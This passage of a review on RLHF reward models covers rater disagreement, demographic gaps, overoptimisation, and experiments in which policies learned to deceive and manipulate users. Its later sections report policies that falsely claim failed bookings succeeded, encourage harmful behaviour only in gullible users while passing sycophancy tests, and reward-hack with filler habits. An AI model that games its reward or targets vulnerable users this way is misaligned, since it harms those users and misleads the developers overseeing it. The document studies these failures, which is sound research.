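Zhang and colleagues tested whether margins could identify contested pairs. They ranked test pairs from smallest margin to largest and measured how reliably the sharply diverging pairs came before the agreed ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Their single-score models got between 0.44 and 0.49. Of two public reward models, the larger did worse, with 0.40 at 70 billion parameters compared with 0.49 at 27 billion.

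Results below 0.5 mean that contested pairs tended to have slightly larger margins than agreed ones. This is probably because people feel strongly when two responses differ conspicuously, for example when one complies and the other refuses, and such differences also produce large margins. Reward models that predict a spread of opinions reached 0.58 to 0.65, so disagreement is partly predictable from the text. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may predict disagreement better.

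### Gaps between demographic groups

When raters disagree, those whose preferences a reward model fails to match may belong to identifiable groups. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, looked for such groups in PRISM, a dataset that includes demographic information about its 1,500 participants. They divided the participants by age, gender, employment, education, marital status, English proficiency, religion, ethnicity and location. What people said they wanted from a chatbot varied most with religion, location and ethnicity. Black and African participants, for example, gave more weight to creativity, diversity and personalisation.

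The researchers then used nine public reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, to score the responses that participants had rated. For each group, they calculated how often each model ranked two responses in the same order as the participant. The gap for an attribute is the difference between the highest and lowest group agreement rates.

| Attribute | Smallest gap among the nine models | Largest gap |
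|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.8 points | 5.6 points |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 |
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 |

The largest gaps are the least trustworthy. PRISM has only three Sikh participants, five Hindus, six followers of folk religions, ten Buddhists and five people with basic English. An agreement rate calculated from 100 comparisons has a standard error of about five points, so very small groups can produce a large gap by chance. The evidence on location is firmer because the groups the researchers tested have 43 to 302 members. Differences between locations were statistically significant for eight of the nine models, but the test treats every comparison as independent even though each participant supplied many.

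A reward model can match one group's choices more often than another's even when the groups' preferences don't conflict. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so different groups judged different conversations, and some conversations may have been harder to judge. Some groups may also have answered less carefully. If a reward model matches 65% of one group's choices, it will match only 62% of the choices of a second group that has the same preferences but picks at random a fifth of the time.

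Li and colleagues suspect that developers recruit raters unevenly around the world, which would mean the gaps come from having too little data from some groups. They also note that real training datasets don't record raters' demographics, so nobody can check this for the reward models they audited. The audit therefore shows that these models predict some groups' choices less well than others', but it doesn't identify the cause.

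A second part of the audit used no votes. The researchers asked GPT-4o to answer controversial questions in at most 50 words, as if it belonged to a given group, and scored the answers with a reward model. The average reward was −6.33 for non-religious answers, −7.08 for Muslim ones and −7.23 for Buddhist ones. Training on such rewards could make a policy sound more secular. But the answers are GPT-4o's impressions of these groups, and no member of any group judged them, so the test is not evidence of conflict or of thin data.

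For a repair, Li and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on pairs of these impersonations that had received very different scores. Their method minimises

(1 − λ) · (r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂))² + λ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where a₁ and a₂ are answers from two groups' perspectives, and θ and θ₀ are the new and original parameters of the reward model. The first term pulls the two scores together and the second limits the damage to everything else the model has learned. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the agreement gap, averaged over the nine attributes, fell from 5.5 points to 3.1. Its accuracy on a standard test of reward models fell by between 5 and 11 points, depending on the type of task.

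A narrower gap doesn't prove that anyone is better off, because a reward model whose scores didn't depend on its input would have hardly any gap. The researchers report that agreement rose for groups the model had served badly and sometimes fell slightly for those it had served well. The method also equalises the scores without taking into account how people would vote. Equal scores are appropriate when the public is evenly divided, but a mistake when most people in both groups prefer the same answer.

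### Answers that raters never see

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studied disagreement directly by giving many people the same choices. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, with four answers to each. One answer was a Llama model's default response, and the researchers selected the other three to cover the two ends and the middle of a scale of values. The main analysis used two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other runs from an emphasis on economic and physical security, called survival values, to an emphasis on self-expression.

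People in every country varied widely. Most were near the middle of the scales, but substantial numbers favoured each combination of values. Since the participants chose among the same answers, this is good evidence that their preferences differ, but not that they form two opposed camps or share a single preference within each country. A separate reward model for each country would still pool people who disagree with one another.

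The researchers also asked 21 language models the same questions. In English, the models' answers were almost all secular and self-expressive, and only 41% of participants scored within the models' range on both scales. This comparison left out every case where a participant chose the default Llama answer, so the 41% may understate how many people are happy with typical chatbot responses.

This uniformity matters for reward models because raters can choose only among the answers they see. On average across the models, only 15% of sets of four answers sampled in the usual way included one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that expressed survival values. Making the sampling more random did not reliably help.

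Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested how this affects training. Using prompts from PRISM, they had GPT-4o simulate a rater that always chose the answer closest to one particular value, then trained Llama models on these choices by DPO and other methods. With ordinary samples, including PRISM's original answers from 21 models, the fine-tuned models expressed the chosen value better than the models without fine-tuning only about half the time. The win rate rose to 70–90% when the researchers instead told a single model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. Because the same GPT-4o judge chose the answers and graded the results, the experiment shows whether a model can learn a value but doesn't test whether people who hold that value would be satisfied.

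Recruiting more raters won't fix this kind of data shortage. A religious community could contribute thousands of comparisons, but if none of them included a religious answer, the reward model still wouldn't learn how to score one.

The researchers used the diverse sets to collect a dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the median rater made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. Larger panels make it easier to recognise real division. If 90% of people prefer one of two answers, the more popular answer will fail to win a majority about one time in 19 with a panel of four, but only about one time in 600 with a panel of ten.

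### Changes within the same rater

Some disagreement may come from raters' working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress, for example from reading many accounts of abuse, may change which answers raters reward. They predict that stressed raters will increasingly prefer answers that validate the user's feelings immediately and leave advice until later.

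If a fraction f of judgements come from raters in this state, and the state raises the chance of picking a response by δ, the response's share of votes rises by f · δ. In one of their illustrations, a fifth of judgements shift by 15 percentage points, which moves an even vote to 53% and creates a reward margin of 0.12. Training at β = 0.25 would raise the relative odds of the favoured response by 62%.

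Collecting more votes under the same conditions would not remove this shift, because it always goes in the same direction. Shared conditions can also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. If 1,000 raters work in teams of 200, and judgements within a team have a correlation of 0.1, the raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

These numbers are hypothetical, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no measured effect. Their evidence that the work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers review violent and abusive material. They propose to check whether raters' choices drift during a session or after distressing prompts, which would require records that companies rarely publish. They also plan a pilot comparing three versions of one public model on 200 prompts. The pilot can test their measures of emotional style, but it can't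 show whether stressed raters caused any differences.

If the effect exists, an audit could mistake it for a lasting conflict between groups, although it is neither that nor a shortage of data. Suppose a company sends most of its distressing material to a workforce in one country. Those raters' choices might then look like a national preference for emotionally reassuring answers, even though shorter shifts would make the difference disappear. Checking the reward model against more votes from the same workforce would not reveal the mistake, because those votes would contain the same effect.

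## How optimisation seeks out badly estimated rewards

A reward model misjudges some responses more than others. In a random sample, its overestimates and underestimates would largely cancel out. But training makes high-scoring responses more common, whether they score highly because they are good or because the reward model overrates them.

### How selection collects errors

Suppose a policy writes 100 equally good answers to a prompt, and each score contains an independent, normally distributed error. Best-of-n then picks the answer with the largest error. The largest of 100 normal draws is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen answer's score is therefore about 2.5 points too high on average if the errors have a standard deviation of 1.0, and about 0.5 points too high if the standard deviation is 0.2.

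This false reward grows slowly with the number of candidates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a standard result that the expected maximum of n normal draws is at most √(2 log n) standard deviations, which is 3.0 for 100 draws and 4.3 for 10,000. Other kinds of error can produce a larger false reward. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) proved that the worst case is √(n − 1) standard deviations, or about 10 for 100 candidates. It occurs when the reward model overrates one answer and makes the same error on all the others.

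Real answers differ in quality too. If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring answer of 100 is about 1.8 points better than average and overrated by about the same amount. Drawing more answers still improves true quality in this case, but true quality can fall, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiment, if the most overrated answers are also worse than the rest.

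Suppose 90% of a policy's answers are of a familiar kind with a true value of 0, and the reward model scores them with an error of 0.2. The other 10% are of a kind with little training data and a true value of −1, and the reward model scores them with an error of 1.0.

| Candidates | Chance that a thinly covered answer wins | Average score of the winner | Average true worth of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
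| 1 | 10% | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.34 | −0.10 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.75 | −0.50 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1.51 | −0.99 |

With ten candidates, poor answers win no more often than they would if the winner were picked at random. But among 1,000 candidates, 100 are poor, and the error in the estimated reward is almost always large enough for at least one of them to win.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a similar effect. The optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor exponential in its reward. Averaged over normal errors with standard deviation s, the error's contribution to this factor is exp(s²/2β²). At a penalty strength of β = 0.5, this is 7.4 when s = 1.0 and 1.08 when s = 0.2. If two kinds of answer are equally good and start out equally common, the badly estimated kind becomes nearly seven times as common as the other. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*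 (2026) derives the general rule that optimisation amplifies whatever is over-represented among the highest-scoring responses. A kind of response can therefore spread even if its average score is ordinary.

High accuracy on ordinary comparisons does little to prevent reward hacking. Bakshi and Bose tested simulated robots that plan by searching for actions that a learned reward model scores highly. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of clips of a robot arm opening a drawer, without knowing the true rewards, and agreed with the true ranking in 97.6% of the pairs that had a clear winner. With a reward model trained on these labels, the robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs under the weakest search, but never under stronger ones. The researchers point out that an error shared by every candidate action does no harm, because it doesn't change the ranking. The damage depends on how much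 the errors vary among the actions the search considers, which accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't measure.

### Bad answers that look good, and good ones that look bad

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) describes two ways that sparse data can mislead training. In Type I reward hacking, a poor response that is rare in the data looks good by chance, and the policy learns to produce it. In Type II, a good response that is rare in the data looks bad by chance, and the policy stops producing it.

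Suppose hardly any raters read Welsh. The policy would learn to write bad Welsh if an ungrammatical Welsh answer won its only comparison, or to reply to Welsh speakers in English if a fluent one lost.

Rashidinejad and Tian proved that one unlucky comparison can mislead DPO and several of its variants. In their Type I example, a policy chooses among three options with rewards between 0 and 1. The data cover the best option well, but a bad option appears only once and happens to win. For datasets of any size, these methods can lose more than 0.15 of reward with a probability of at least 10%. The 10% comes from multiplying two probabilities. If a dataset contains one comparison with the bad option on average, it contains exactly one about 37% of the time, and when two options differ by 1 point, a rater picks the worse one 27% of the time.

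The Type II example starts with the best available policy, and training makes it worse by more than 0.1, again with a probability of at least 10%.

Penalties for moving away from the starting policy don't prevent either failure, because they don't depend on how much data there is on each response. A policy can stay close to its starting point and still favour a response that it already produced fairly often but raters hardly ever judged. The proofs still hold if the comparisons come from a different model, as they often do when developers reuse public datasets. One of the methods, χPO, has stronger guarantees when the comparisons come from the starting policy.

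Type I mistakes are easier to discover after deployment because the policy often produces the overrated answers. After a Type II mistake, the policy stops producing the good answers, so a small group of users may never learn that it could once write them.

### Does conflict make the estimates noisier?

Both failures come from having too little data. Disagreement between raters would also cause them if an evenly divided vote were harder to estimate than a one-sided one.

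Suppose n people compare two answers and a share q prefer the first. The Bradley-Terry reward difference is the log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)). The observed share has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n), and a small change in the share changes the log-odds by 1/(q(1 − q)) times as much. Multiplying the two gives the reward difference a standard error of about 1/√(nq(1 − q)).

| Division of opinion | 10 votes | 100 votes | 1,000 votes |
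|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 75/25 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 95/5 | 1.45 | 0.46 | 0.15 |

An even split gives the most precise estimate. The formula is only approximate for small samples. If 95% of people agree, ten votes will be unanimous about 60% of the time, and the fitted reward difference will then be infinite unless something in training limits it.

Disagreement among raters makes it easier to get the sign of a preference wrong. If 55% of people prefer an answer, it will get fewer than half of 100 votes about 13% of the time. But the error in the score is usually small. A 45–55 result gives a reward difference of −0.20 instead of +0.20. For an evenly divided pair, the typical error reaches 1.0 only when there are about four votes.

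A small error in a pooled score can still greatly reduce one group's utility. If half of the users value an answer at 3 and the other half value it at −3, which half gets the outcome it prefers may depend on sampling error. Each half's utility changes with the outcome, even though the average utility stays the same.

Real reward models also combine information from many pairs. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares a reward model with a method that estimates every pair of responses separately. If there are K responses and a single reward explains everyone's choices, the reward model has a smaller upper bound on its errors, by a factor of about √K. When groups want different things, a single reward often can't explain the choices, so this advantage may come with a systematic error.

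*AlpacaFarm* (2023), which uses language models as simulated raters, provides the closest test comparing the effects of rater disagreement and random noise. It trained reward models on labels from varied simulated raters, with some labels flipped at random, and then applied best-of-n sampling. The differences between the raters were not enough to cause overoptimisation. The lowest tested flip rate that caused it was 25%.

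This result doesn't show that conflict is harmless. Suppose a quarter of raters want the exact opposite of everyone else, and a randomly chosen rater judges each pair. The labels then have the same statistical distribution as the majority's labels with a quarter flipped at random. Training a reward model on either set should therefore produce the same overoptimisation by the majority's standards. The simulated raters in AlpacaFarm probably disagreed much less than this.

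In both cases, an answer that would have won 60% of comparisons wins only 55%, and detecting this smaller lead takes about four times as much data. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that random flips mainly made reward models less confident and, up to a point, did not change their accuracy. Conflict between groups may likewise shrink the real differences between scores, so that estimation errors are large in comparison.

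### How much a small group loses by supplying little data

Aouad and colleagues' scaling law gives a rough idea of the cost of scarce data. Their model has a large collection of possible responses, whose gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any given prompt, a fraction p of these responses is relevant. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most K nats, no method can raise the average gold reward by more than

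σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The first limit, σ√(2K), applies because a policy that stays close to one chosen without knowledge of the rewards can't gain much. The second comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The developer knows nothing about the others, so choosing one of them gives an average reward. Training can at most find the best of about 2pM normal draws, which is the same kind of selection as in best-of-n. A larger p means comparisons made for one prompt are more useful for other prompts.

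Aouad and colleagues proved that this bound also holds when raters make random mistakes. For their smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward, although a plain logarithm explained 99.0%.

Applying the bound to a group is an extrapolation, because the original work didn't study groups. Suppose a group supplies 5% of 300,000 comparisons, and its preferences are so unusual that only its own 15,000 comparisons help a model learn them. If the KL limit isn't the tighter constraint, the group's bound is 12% lower than the full dataset's when p = 1, and 27% lower when p = 0.001. If the KL limit is about 3.4 nats, roughly the divergence of best-of-80, the two bounds are equal even when p = 0.001, because the KL limit is the tighter constraint for both.

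Scarcity alone may therefore matter less than conflict, which harmed Group B in the jokes example without any estimation error.

However, the bound applies to the best possible method, and an ordinary reward model could do much worse with 15,000 comparisons. Nor does the bound cover what happens if the policy moves too far. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL limit of about log(pM). When p = 0.001, the limit is 5.7 nats for the full dataset but only 2.7 for the group's comparisons. A developer who used the full-dataset limit would allow about twice as much optimisation as the group's data can support.

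### When opposite wishes cancel out

Conflict between raters might also cause reward hacking by making minor features more important. Suppose half the raters want blunt feedback, the other half want gentle feedback, and everyone slightly favours longer answers. With enough data, a pooled reward model learns that bluntness makes no difference on average. If two answers differ only in bluntness and length, length alone determines which scores higher.

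Suppose content differences usually contribute a standard deviation of 1 point to scores, length differences contribute 0.2 points, and answer lengths have a standard deviation of 80 words. Best-of-100 then picks answers about 39 words longer than average. If the content differences cancel out, it picks answers about 200 words longer than average.

The effect depends on how developers optimise the policy. Training with a fixed β multiplies the odds of a longer answer by the same factor whether or not the content is contested. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the original version of GRPO instead subtracts the average reward for several responses to the same prompt from each response's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of those rewards. In the example above, this division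 makes the push towards longer answers about five times as strong when the differences in content cancel out.

Baldo and colleagues used a version without this division, and trivial features still spread through the model's outputs. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write counselling replies and stories, using one reward model based on psychologists' preferences between replies and another based on human preferences between stories. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end of training, almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The model's score on a counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, although the reward kept rising. One reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless, so raters who judge replies one at a time have little reason to object. The researchers didn't measure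 disagreement between raters, so the experiment doesn't show that disagreement made these habits more likely.

Complete cancellation may be uncommon in practice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that reward models often gave contested answers decisive scores instead of nearly equal ones. Features such as length could be responsible, but the researchers did not test this. Length was one of the most common reasons for disagreement in their data, so it isn't always a minor feature.

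Penalising length, an obvious remedy, can make a different problem worse, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using GRPO, with and without a per-token penalty. The penalty shortened the answers but also made the model sound more confident, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. The researchers use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where suppressing one feature that raises the score leads the policy to exploit another correlated with it.

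Standard tests can miss the problem. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score calculated on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful repair from a substitution, even if the testers know the true reward of every response in the set. The policy may later write responses that the set doesn't represent. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. They recommend optimising a policy against the repaired reward and then measuring several features of its answers. They didn't study groups of raters, but the same reasoning suggests checking for harm to a particular group by asking its members to rate the optimised policy's answers.

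### What retraining the reward model repairs

Developers can also collect comparisons of the trained policy's answers, retrain the reward model and optimise again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this process. The gold reward came from a reward model with 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million.

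In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergence. The improvements shrank after about three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained. Keeping the comparisons from every round and restarting from the original policy each time was the most reliable approach. Policies that continued from an overoptimised version often failed to recover.

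Retraining works because the new comparisons cover the kinds of answers the policy has started to produce. Bakshi and Bose likewise found that, of the remedies they tried, labelling their planner's own behaviour helped most. Retraining should correct many Type I mistakes. It is less useful for Type II mistakes, since a policy that has stopped writing a certain kind of answer won't supply new examples for raters to judge. Keeping the old comparisons preserves any earlier evidence about such answers but doesn't add to it.

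New training data can also lead to new forms of hacking. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs to the counselling reward model's original set of about 30,000. Each new pair contrasted a high-scoring reply with none of the known bad habits and a reply with at least one. The retrained model was about as accurate as the original (78.6% compared with 78.5%), but the policy hacked it again, mostly in new ways. This was a harder test than Wolf and colleagues' in one respect, because the researchers built the pairs automatically from known problems and collected no new human judgements. They had more success with Dynalize, which uses a language model to look for new habits during training and adds a penalty for each one. With Dynalize, the final counselling score was 3.80 instead of 3.37.

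Neither study included groups with different preferences. Retraining with the same mix of raters would not correct a badly chosen target, like the one in the college-aid example.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have tracked each group's gold reward while a policy is optimised against a reward model trained on the groups' pooled labels. Such an experiment would need a separate gold reward for each group. Repeating it with more data would help to separate the causes of any fall in gold reward, since only a fall caused by estimation errors should shrink.

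Some papers make the claim without such a test. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that averaging inconsistent preferences creates artefacts that models learn to exploit. This is plausible, and the length example above shows one way it could happen, but the paper supports it only with general evidence about reward hacking. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) argues more cautiously that optimisation may amplify biases in preference data and strengthen majority views.

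The closest experiments don't test whether optimising a pooled reward first raises and then lowers the minority's reward. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) trained policies on data dominated by one group and found that a single reward model served the minority relatively poorly. But it compared the groups after training, so its results can't show a rise and fall during training. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports separate scores for a minority and a majority as the minority's share changes, but it compares methods that already take groups into account. In *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), each user has their own reward model, so there is no pooled reward to exploit.

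*Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) followed two groups during training, but with simulated raters and a hopping robot. One group rewarded forward speed and the other rewarded height. Early in training, their votes differed enough to identify the groups. Later, the robot's behaviour satisfied both groups, and the disagreement disappeared. Some disagreements about chatbots might also disappear as the answers improve, but no single summary can satisfy both raters who want a long one and raters who want a short one.

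## When the policy can tell which users are easy to please

In most of the examples so far, the policy had no information about who would judge its answers, so it could raise its reward only with answers that did well on average. But when people use chatbots in everyday life, the person who rates an answer is usually the person who asked the question. The conversation reveals something about that person, and many products also keep notes on users from earlier chats. A policy trained on users' ratings can therefore learn to give each kind of user the answers that kind of user rates highly.

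Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a few users give high ratings to answers that harm them. Their experiment is the closest demonstration so far that a policy can learn to exploit a subpopulation, although language models played all the users.

### Training on simulated ratings

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already had safety training. In each round, the chat model answered thousands of simulated users, and a second language model played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. They updated the chat model with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good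 or bad instead of from pairs. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

They built four environments, with about 130,000 opening situations in total.

| Environment | Situation | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A user wants to give in to a harmful temptation, such as drinking or theft | To encourage the user |
| Booking-assistance | A booking fails, but the user can't see the error message | To claim that it succeeded, or to talk the user out of booking |
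| Action-advice | A user is unsure whether to do something risky, and enjoys it if they go ahead | To play down the risks |
| Political-questions | A user's wording reveals their opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In the first runs, every simulated user gave exploitable feedback. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued, although the original model had behaved almost entirely properly outside action-advice. The same happened with three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The researchers tuned the Gemma-2 runs less carefully, so they consider the harm measured there a lower bound.

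### Two exploitable users in a hundred

In booking-assistance, any user could be fooled, because none of them sees the error message. In therapy-talk, many people would probably rate a difficult truth above encouragement to drink, so the researchers divided the users into two kinds. Exploitable users, whose profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, gave high ratings to answers that validated their plans. The others were described as independent and gave high ratings to answers that were kind but set limits.

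When only 2% of users were exploitable, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and continued to treat the rest properly. The researchers' summary of the work, *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, reports that exploitable users received almost the same amount of harmful behaviour whatever their share of the population.

One pair of test conversations shows how precisely the policy distinguished between users. In both, a restaurant owner called Mateo had shouted at his sous-chef and his wife and wanted help with his anger. Only his character traits differed between the two profiles. When the profile described Mateo as open to feedback, the policy praised him for facing the problem and offered to explore its causes. When it described him as believing the chatbot's advice was infallible, the policy told him that his staff and family were weak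 and that he should dominate them.

The share of exploitable users matters so little because the formula for the optimal policy sets the probabilities of answers separately for each prompt x. If x includes the user's profile, the best policy for an exploitable user depends only on how such users rate answers, not on how many other users there are. In practice the policy still needs enough examples to learn the pattern. The researchers suggest that the number of examples matters more than their share, and a service with a million rated conversations would have 20,000 from a 2% minority. More data would make this kind of targeting more accurate.

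The policy can also learn to target users by a cue unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the policy learned that users who liked red were exploitable and users who liked blue were not. It learned this faster than it had with the descriptions of gullibility, perhaps because calling a user gullible had made the safety-trained model more careful. Another version had no profiles and used the same opening messages for both kinds of user, so the policy could only tell them apart by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

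However, half the users were exploitable in these follow-ups, while the 2% result relied on profiles that more or less stated who was gullible. The published tests don't cover a rare minority with only faint cues, which would be harder for the policy to identify. The ratings are also artificial, since the researchers instructed the feedback model to reward validation when it played an exploitable user. The experiment therefore shows what a policy learns if a few people rate answers this way, but doesn't measure how many people do.

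### Why ordinary tests missed it

Williams and colleagues ran two public tests of sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) and one of toxic language. Before training, the model scored 0.14 and 0.31 for sycophancy and 0.12 for toxicity. After training on therapy talk with 2% of users exploitable, it scored 0.13, 0.30 and 0.10, which is very slightly better on all three tests.

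The test questions came without user profiles, so they never contained the cue that triggered the harmful behaviour. Drawing test users at random from the real population would help only a little. Even if every exploitable user received a harmful answer, the overall rate of harmful answers would rise by two percentage points. Someone who read 30 randomly chosen conversations would have a 55% chance of seeing no exploitable users.

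Average utility can hide the damage too. If training makes answers 0.2 points better for 98% of users and 5 points worse for the other 2%, the average still rises by about 0.1. The exploited 2% also give higher ratings, even though their answers got worse.

A better test would add profiles of different kinds of users to the questions. In a discussion below their summary, the researchers guessed that this would produce much worse scores, and thought developers could feasibly run such tests periodically on every user's stored memory. They expected the tests to catch some of the harmful behaviour, but probably not all. Reading the model's reasoning was also an unreliable way to detect it. When the researchers asked trained models to think before answering, the models occasionally wrote openly about exploiting a user's weakness, but far more often they argued that the harmful advice was good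 for the user.

Adding standard safety data to the training, or using another language model to filter out harmful conversations, helped prevent the problem in some environments but did little in others. Sometimes the policy switched to subtler manipulation. The safety data also improved the benchmark scores of a model that was still manipulating users, which could give its developers false confidence.

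### How much protection anonymity gives

The researchers note a limit to their result. A policy normally has no information about the paid raters who will judge it, so it can't adapt its answers to their individual weaknesses. It can still exploit what works on average, such as weaknesses that nearly everyone shares. Williams and colleagues cite a user study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which RLHF taught models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the work, Carroll made the same distinction and added that any memory or other information about raters lets a model exploit their particular vulnerabilities.

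Anonymity is a matter of degree, and an invented example shows how much is needed. Suppose exploitable users, who make up 2% of the population, rate encouragement of a harmful plan 3 points above honest advice. The original policy encourages such plans 1% of the time, and developers train it at β = 0.5. The reward is the average rating from everyone who might have written the same conversation. The table shows how often the trained policy encourages the plan at different probabilities that the user is exploitable, given the conversation.

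| Probability that the user is exploitable | If other users rate encouragement 3 points below honest advice | If other users rate it 0.5 points below |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (no cue) | 0.003% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.03% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 1% | 11% |
| 80% | 27% | 50% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

When the policy has no cue about which users are easy to please, training makes the harmful answer rarer for everybody, so the majority's ratings protect the minority. If the majority strongly dislikes the answer, training makes it more common only when the user is more likely than not to be exploitable. If the majority only mildly dislikes it, a probability of about 14% is enough. Anonymity therefore protects people better against shocking advice than against flattery, which most other users would find only slightly annoying.

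People who write their own prompts, as the participants in PRISM did, reveal their interests and often their opinions. Williams and colleagues make an exception to their argument for raters who chat with the model themselves, because those conversations leak information about the rater. Even when paid raters judge other people's prompts, a prompt can reveal which group its rater belongs to. Only someone who reads Welsh can judge the answers to a Welsh prompt, so the policy can learn what readers of Welsh reward without identifying any individual.

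But a user's group is often a poor predictor of what that user will reward. The YouGov survey described earlier found wide differences of opinion within each of its five countries, so an Italian prompt is weak evidence about whether its writer prefers traditional or secular answers. A stated opinion is a much stronger cue. In the political-questions environment, the policy could tell from the user's wording which answer would please them, without a profile.

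### Evidence from real users

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for vulnerable users in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They used an automated tool that summarises conversations without showing them to researchers. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. They also looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. For example, the chatbot might confirm a user's belief in a conspiracy against them, or write all of a user's messages to a romantic partner. Severe cases of the most common type, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

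Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received thumbs up more often than average. Some users sent messages the chatbot had written, then regretted it and felt the words weren't their own. So a small vulnerable minority exists, and people sometimes reward answers that may be bad for them. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the riskier response. However, Sharma and colleagues didn't train a policy on these ratings, and they note that the high ratings might reflect a real wish to let someone else decide.

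In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used real reactions to train a reward model that predicted whether a user of Meta's chatbot would give an answer a heart. They optimised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for this reward and for separate helpfulness and safety rewards, then tested the results on live users. A small weight on the heart reward raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and three times that weight raised it by 28%. The model's tone became more bubbly, its helpfulness score fell, and strong optimisation could produce repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

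This is reward hacking with real users, but these overall figures don't show whether the policy treated some people differently. There is reason to check, because users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, and the hearts were concentrated in a few kinds of conversation, including those where people were bonding with the AI. When feedback is this rare, a small group can have a large influence. If 2% of users give hearts ten times as often as everyone else, they supply 17% of all hearts. The reward model's input also included up to ten turns of the conversation, which is enough to identify many of the people who tend to give hearts.

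The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The model did well in automated tests and in a small user trial that relied on aggregate measures. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users liked it.

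The episode shows that user ratings can push a widely used model towards flattery and that average approval can hide the problem from its developers. It provides little evidence about subgroups, because OpenAI published no breakdown by type of user. The company had seen user memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The change was noticeable enough that OpenAI reversed it within days. A policy that flattered only 2% of users would probably have attracted much less attention.

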